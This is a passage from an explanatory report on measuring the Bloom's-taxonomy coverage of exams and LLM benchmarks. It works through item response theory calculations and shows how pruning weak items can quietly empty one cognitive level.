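Some steps are easier for people than for particular models. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* compares students and GPT-4 on 197 questions. GPT-4 tended to do well where the students did well, but it failed some questions on which students scored between 50% and 90%. These mostly required mathematical derivations and long calculations. The difficulty came from the number of steps that had to be correct, which a Bloom level does not measure. This weakness may be much smaller in newer reasoning models.

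A model may also solve an item differently from how its author intended. Eggleston and Rabb (2026), in *Before Detection*, had ChatGPT-5.2 answer 21 engineering questions and then name the Bloom level of each solution. It labelled 13 solutions as analyse, 7 as apply, and none as evaluate or create, although the instructors had placed four questions at those two highest levels. The model's labels for its own work are weak evidence of how it solved the problems, but they show that the level of an answer can differ from the level of the question.

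*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) assigns Bloom levels to parts of the reasoning that models write out before answering maths problems, then uses those labels to predict whether the answer is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, a prediction based only on length ranked the correct one higher 61% of the time. Adding the share of each Bloom level and the order in which the levels occurred raised this to 68%. The kind of thinking in a solution therefore helps somewhat in predicting whether a model will succeed, even when every problem comes from the same subject.

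## Checking coverage again after weak questions are removed

Exam makers often prune an exam by removing items that fail to separate strong test takers from weak ones. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pruning benchmarks because answers may leak into training data, so fewer items separate models over time. But if most of the removed items are at one Bloom level, pruning can nearly empty that level, and the old coverage profile no longer describes the exam.

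### Four exams and the systems that took them

Guinet and colleagues generated and pruned four exams, each from a different collection of documents:

| Collection | Size | Items in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Help pages for Amazon's cloud services | 1,249 pages | 275 |
| Abstracts of research papers | 13,000 abstracts | 381 |
| StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 977 questions with their top answers | 148 |
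| Company filings with the US financial regulator | 493 sections | 515 |

The published item counts are approximate. For StackExchange, the model generated 326 candidate items and the filters rejected 148, which should leave 178.

Each test taker was a system that combined a language model (Mistral-7B or one of two sizes of Llama 2), a prompt with zero, one or two example questions, and a way of supplying documents. Five of the ways of supplying documents were search methods, such as keyword matching. The other two, included for comparison, supplied either no document or the exact passage behind each question. The paper reports 45 systems, but combining three models, three prompts and seven ways of supplying documents would give 63.

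The choice of documents could matter more than the choice of model. On the StackExchange exam, the larger Llama 2 got 38% of the items right without documents and 76% with the best search method.

To separate these effects, Guinet and colleagues split each system's ability into a sum:

ability = model + document source + prompt

On the StackExchange exam, the larger Llama 2 contributed 0.40, the best search method 1.06 and a prompt with one example 0.02, for a total ability of 1.48. Mistral without documents or examples had an ability of −2.75, the sum of −0.59, −1.39 and −0.77. Because each ability is a sum of such contributions, thirteen numbers describe the abilities of all the systems.

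### How much an item reveals about ability

A test taker's answer to a good item narrows down their ability. The item information function measures by how much, using the same discrimination d, difficulty b and guessing chance g as the three-parameter model:

information = d² × ((P − g) / (1 − g))² × (1 − P) / P

Here P is the test taker's chance of a correct answer. For a four-option item with g = 0.25 and a test taker whose ability equals b, P is 0.625. The second factor is (0.375/0.75)², or 0.25, and the third is 0.375/0.625, or 0.6. The information is therefore 0.15 × d². An item with d = 1.2 gives 0.216, while one with d = 0.4 gives 0.024.

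The information from an exam's items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items that each give 0.216 produce a standard error of about 0.22. A hundred items that each give 0.024 produce a standard error of 0.65, and matching the first exam would take 900 of them.

An item's information also depends on the test taker's ability. If that ability is 3 points above b, the item with d = 1.2 gives only 0.028, because the test taker almost always gets it right. A well-written recall item can therefore be useful for comparing weak systems even when it is nearly useless for comparing strong ones.

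### Which Bloom levels were most informative

For the StackExchange exam, Guinet and colleagues averaged the information of the items at each Bloom level and plotted the averages against ability. Items at the "evaluate" and "understand" levels were the most informative, and those at the "remember" level were the least. Pruning this exam would therefore probably remove mostly "remember" items.

That result may be unreliable because the keyword program assigned the levels. If it labelled a recall item as "evaluate" because the item contained the word "choose", the item's information counted towards the wrong average.

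The exam is also small, with 148 items, or about 25 per level if they were spread evenly. Discrimination averaged 1.16 over the exam, with a standard deviation of 0.44, so chance alone could make the averages of two 25-item levels differ by about 0.24. With 10 items each, they could differ by almost 0.4. The paper doesn't give the number of items at each level, so readers can't tell how much of the gap between remember and evaluate is noise.

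The way the researchers fitted the model may also have made easy items look less informative than they were. They restricted b to between 0.01 and 1, and g to between 0.2 and 0.4. Within those limits, a system with ability 0 can have at most a 70% chance of answering any item correctly, so the model can't describe an item that nearly every system gets right. Abilities on the StackExchange exam averaged −0.10, and for such a group the model's closest fit to an item that easy is a nearly flat curve, which means a low d. If the remember items were the easiest, this limit alone could have made some of them look uninformative.

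### What pruning did to the four exams

In each round, Guinet and colleagues discarded roughly the tenth of the items with the lowest d before refitting the model.

The average information per item rose steadily for the cloud and research exams. The StackExchange exam also improved but levelled off sooner. For the company filings exam, the average rose in some rounds and fell in others. The researchers wanted to distinguish better among the best systems, but the gains on the cloud and research exams were mostly at low to medium ability. Only the filings exam changed mainly at high ability.

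Removing weak items raises the average information per item but lowers the total, which determines how precisely the exam measures ability. Suppose 90 items in an exam give 0.216 each and another 10 give 0.024. The total is 19.7 and the average is 0.197. Without the 10 weak items, the average rises to 0.216 but the total falls to 19.4, so the shorter exam is very slightly less precise. Item response theory already gives weak items little weight when it estimates ability, so the main benefit of removing them is a shorter exam.

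The paper plots the information after each round but doesn't report how many items were left at each Bloom level, so it doesn't show whether the pruned exams still tested recall or any other level.

### Too few test takers, and too similar

Pruning works only if the estimates of discrimination are precise enough to identify the weak items. The simpler measure of discrimination is the point-biserial correlation. If an item's true correlation is 0.30 and 45 independent test takers answer it, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14 and could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.03 to 0.57. With 300 test takers, the standard error is about 0.05.

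The systems in this study were also far from independent, because each used one of three language models. If Llama 2 misread a question, it probably did so with several search methods, so the same mistake counted many times. Chen and colleagues write that item response theory typically needs 300 or more models with independent answers. They had only eight models, which was too few, and those models' answers were also correlated.

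A large pool of models can contain few distinct test takers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but they represented only 50 combinations of model family and size.

Picking items by their estimated discrimination also favours items whose estimates are too high by chance. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models, split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked their discrimination in the other. On two safety benchmarks, the items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Guinet and colleagues tried priors but dropped them because they made little difference,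 though their upper limit of 1.5 on d also prevents the most extreme estimates.

Discrimination can also change with an item's wording. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) compared translations of the same maths problems in 11 languages, using answers from 102 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement across languages was 0.53 on which items were harder, but only 0.19 on which items discriminated better. The researchers then kept the more informative half of each of several sets of MMLU questions and used it to rank models left out of the fit. This ranking correlated with the full set's ranking at 0.93 when they selected items by difficulty alone, and at 0.83 when they also used discrimination.

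However, some evidence suggests that discrimination estimates change little with the choice of models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) repeatedly drew 72 models at random from a pool of 122 and calculated the discrimination of 1,000 items each time. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 across draws. But the draws shared many models, so their estimates agree more than those from two separate groups would. A high correlation over all 1,000 items is also only weak evidence that the same items would fall in the bottom tenth each time.

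If an exam is only for ranking a few dozen related systems, its maker can safely remove an item that every system answers correctly. Repeatedly removing the lowest-rated tenth of the items is riskier, because the later rounds depend on small differences between uncertain estimates of item quality.

### Pruning the 200-item exam

The invented 200-item exam shows what five rounds of pruning could do to a coverage profile. If each round removes about a tenth of the remaining items, the exam shrinks to 180, 162, 146, 131 and finally 118 items. Suppose the test takers can look up the source text and rarely miss a recall item, so most of the removed items are at remember:

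| Bloom level | Items before | Items after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 60 | 14 | 30% | 12% |
| Understand | 40 | 26 | 20% | 22% |
| Apply | 40 | 32 | 20% | 27% |
| Analyse | 30 | 24 | 15% | 20% |
| Evaluate | 20 | 15 | 10% | 13% |
| Create | 10 | 7 | 5% | 6% |

The remember level has lost 46 of its 60 items, but normalised entropy has risen from 0.93 to 0.95, because remember was the largest level and cutting it brought the first few levels closer in size. The distance from even shares has barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.19. Anyone who checked the pruned exam with an evenness score would conclude that its coverage was as good as before or slightly better.

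The distance between the old and new profiles, calculated like the distance from a target, does show the loss:

(18.1 + 2.0 + 7.1 + 5.3 + 2.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 18.1 percentage points, or 0.18

The exam maker can judge whether the change matters for the baking course by checking the exam's distance from that course's target. The distance rises from 0.10 to 0.16, mainly because the target is 25% remember items and the exam now has 12%.

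The number of items at each level matters as well as the level's share of the exam. With 14 remember items instead of 60, the margin of error for a score near 50% at that level doubles from 13 to 26 points. Create's share rises slightly, but it has only 7 items left, so its margin grows from 31 to 37 points.

Pruning can also change grades. The student who got 75.5% on the full exam did best on the remember items. With the same accuracy at each level, the student would get about 71% on the pruned exam.

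### Uneven losses in real benchmarks

A filter that removes few items overall can remove many from one category. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected answers from 114 models on 20,986 items. Before fitting their model, they dropped items on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer, and a few where the most common answer was tied or invalid. The filter removed 9% of the items overall, but 32% of the safety items in one benchmark and 34% of the easy safety items in another. It removed only two of 1,285 very hard maths problems. These categories are topics rather than Bloom levels, but a level with many easy items could shrink in the same way.

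Checking that the models still rank in the same order won't reveal such a loss. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) shortened benchmarks by removing questions that closely resembled others. In one case they reduced a set of 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to 281. The share of maths questions fell from 12.5% to 6.4%, while that of biology questions rose from 5.9% to 11.7%. At settings this mild, the models' ranking still had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the original. A model that is good at maths is often good at biology too, so the ranking can stay much the same despite a large change in what the questions cover.

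### Reading weak items before deleting them

Some weak items only need a correction. Suppose the yeast question from the start of the report gives 60 °C as the correct answer instead of 35 °C. Test takers who know the material choose 35 °C and lose the mark, so the item's discrimination is negative and pruning removes it. Correcting the answer would keep a good remember item in the exam.

Land and Bikel looked for such errors by checking whether stronger models were more likely to disagree with the answer key. Of the items they flagged, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the others. The language model GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading arguments for both answers, so they are not certain.

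The method needs a varied group of models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, 98% had real errors when the method used all 114 models, 90% with 29 models and 71% with 7. A small group can still produce a useful list of items to review, but someone should check each item before correcting or deleting it.

Other weak items have two defensible answers, or distractors so implausible that everyone avoids them. A writer can often repair these without changing the Bloom level. A sound item that everyone answers correctly needs no repair, and whether to keep it depends on the purpose of the exam.

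### Keeping the levels, and what it costs

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, remove items that more than 95% of models get right or whose point-biserial correlation is below 0.1. They warn that a shortened benchmark may overemphasise narrow skills unless its maker balances the content. An exam's maker can balance Bloom levels in several ways.

One way to preserve coverage is to remove the weakest tenth of the items at each level. Another is to set a minimum for each level, such as half its original items, and stop removing items from a level once it reaches that minimum. In the 200-item exam, only the remember level would reach its minimum, keeping 30 items instead of 14.

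| Method | Items left | Remember items | Distance from baking-course target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0.10 |
| Pruning all levels together | 118 | 14 (12%) | 0.16 |
| Pruning within levels | 118 | 35 (30%) | 0.11 |
| Minimum of half the original items | 134 | 30 (22%) | 0.09 |

Pruning within levels preserves the old profile, including its faults. It also keeps 21 weak remember-level items and removes 21 stronger items from the other levels. If the weak items each provide 0.024 units of information and all the others 0.216, the standard error of the ability estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.22. That small loss of precision is acceptable if the exam has to cover recall.

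A minimum number of items per level works best here because the original exam had slightly too many Remember items for the course. It requires 16 extra items and lets the exam maker remove weak items freely elsewhere. But each level's share of the exam can still drift, and a minimum set too high keeps bad items in the exam. The Create level is so small that a minimum of 10 items would prevent any pruning there.

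The exam maker can also generate replacements, which Guinet and colleagues mention as a direction for future work. In the pruned exam, 31 more remember items would bring that level back to 30%. Only 14 of the original 60 survived pruning, so if new items survive at the same rate, the model would have to write about 133 to yield 31. Writing them takes little effort, but someone has to label them, and test takers have to answer them to show which ones discriminate. This is feasible when the test takers are language models but much harder with a class of students.

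BloomQA's items come in matched sets, so removing every item on one practice keeps the levels in balance. Chen and colleagues removed six practices on which the models did worse than guessing, five on diet and one on caregiving. The models' estimated accuracy changed by at most 6 points, and their ranking stayed the same. The drawback is that removing a whole practice because of a faulty remember item also discards a good analyse item.

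Exam designers can also weigh each item's statistics and content together. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark whose makers combined statistical filtering with content review. When several items tested nearly the same thing, they preferred the one with better statistics and a clearer contribution to coverage. This takes more human work than an automatic rule, but it can remove the tenth question about yeast and temperature before the only one about salt.

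### When a level should go

A benchmark whose only purpose is to rank strong models can drop its remember-level items if every model answers them correctly, because they take time to run and don't affect the order. FLAME excludes lower levels by design, keeping only hard items at apply or above. The description of such a benchmark should state which levels it leaves out, so that nobody takes a high score as evidence about recall.

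The same items should stay in an exam that certifies what people know. If all the students in a nursing course know the maximum dose of a drug, a question about it has zero discrimination, but their teacher still needs to know that they all got it right. Removing such items from a graded exam after the students have answered them would also take away marks that everyone had earned by learning the material.

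Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, kept both the items that separated models and those that did not in a benchmark on Indian financial regulation. All twelve models scored the same on 148 of the 406 items, more than a third of the benchmark. Pall had built it to cover the field, and argues that coverage and discrimination are different goals. The full set can show what the models know, but the amount of evidence for their ranking depends on how many items separate them.

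An exam maker who drops a Bloom level can keep a few of that level's questions outside the main score and run them on every new system. A question that all the current systems answer correctly may still reveal that a later system's search method no longer finds the right documents.
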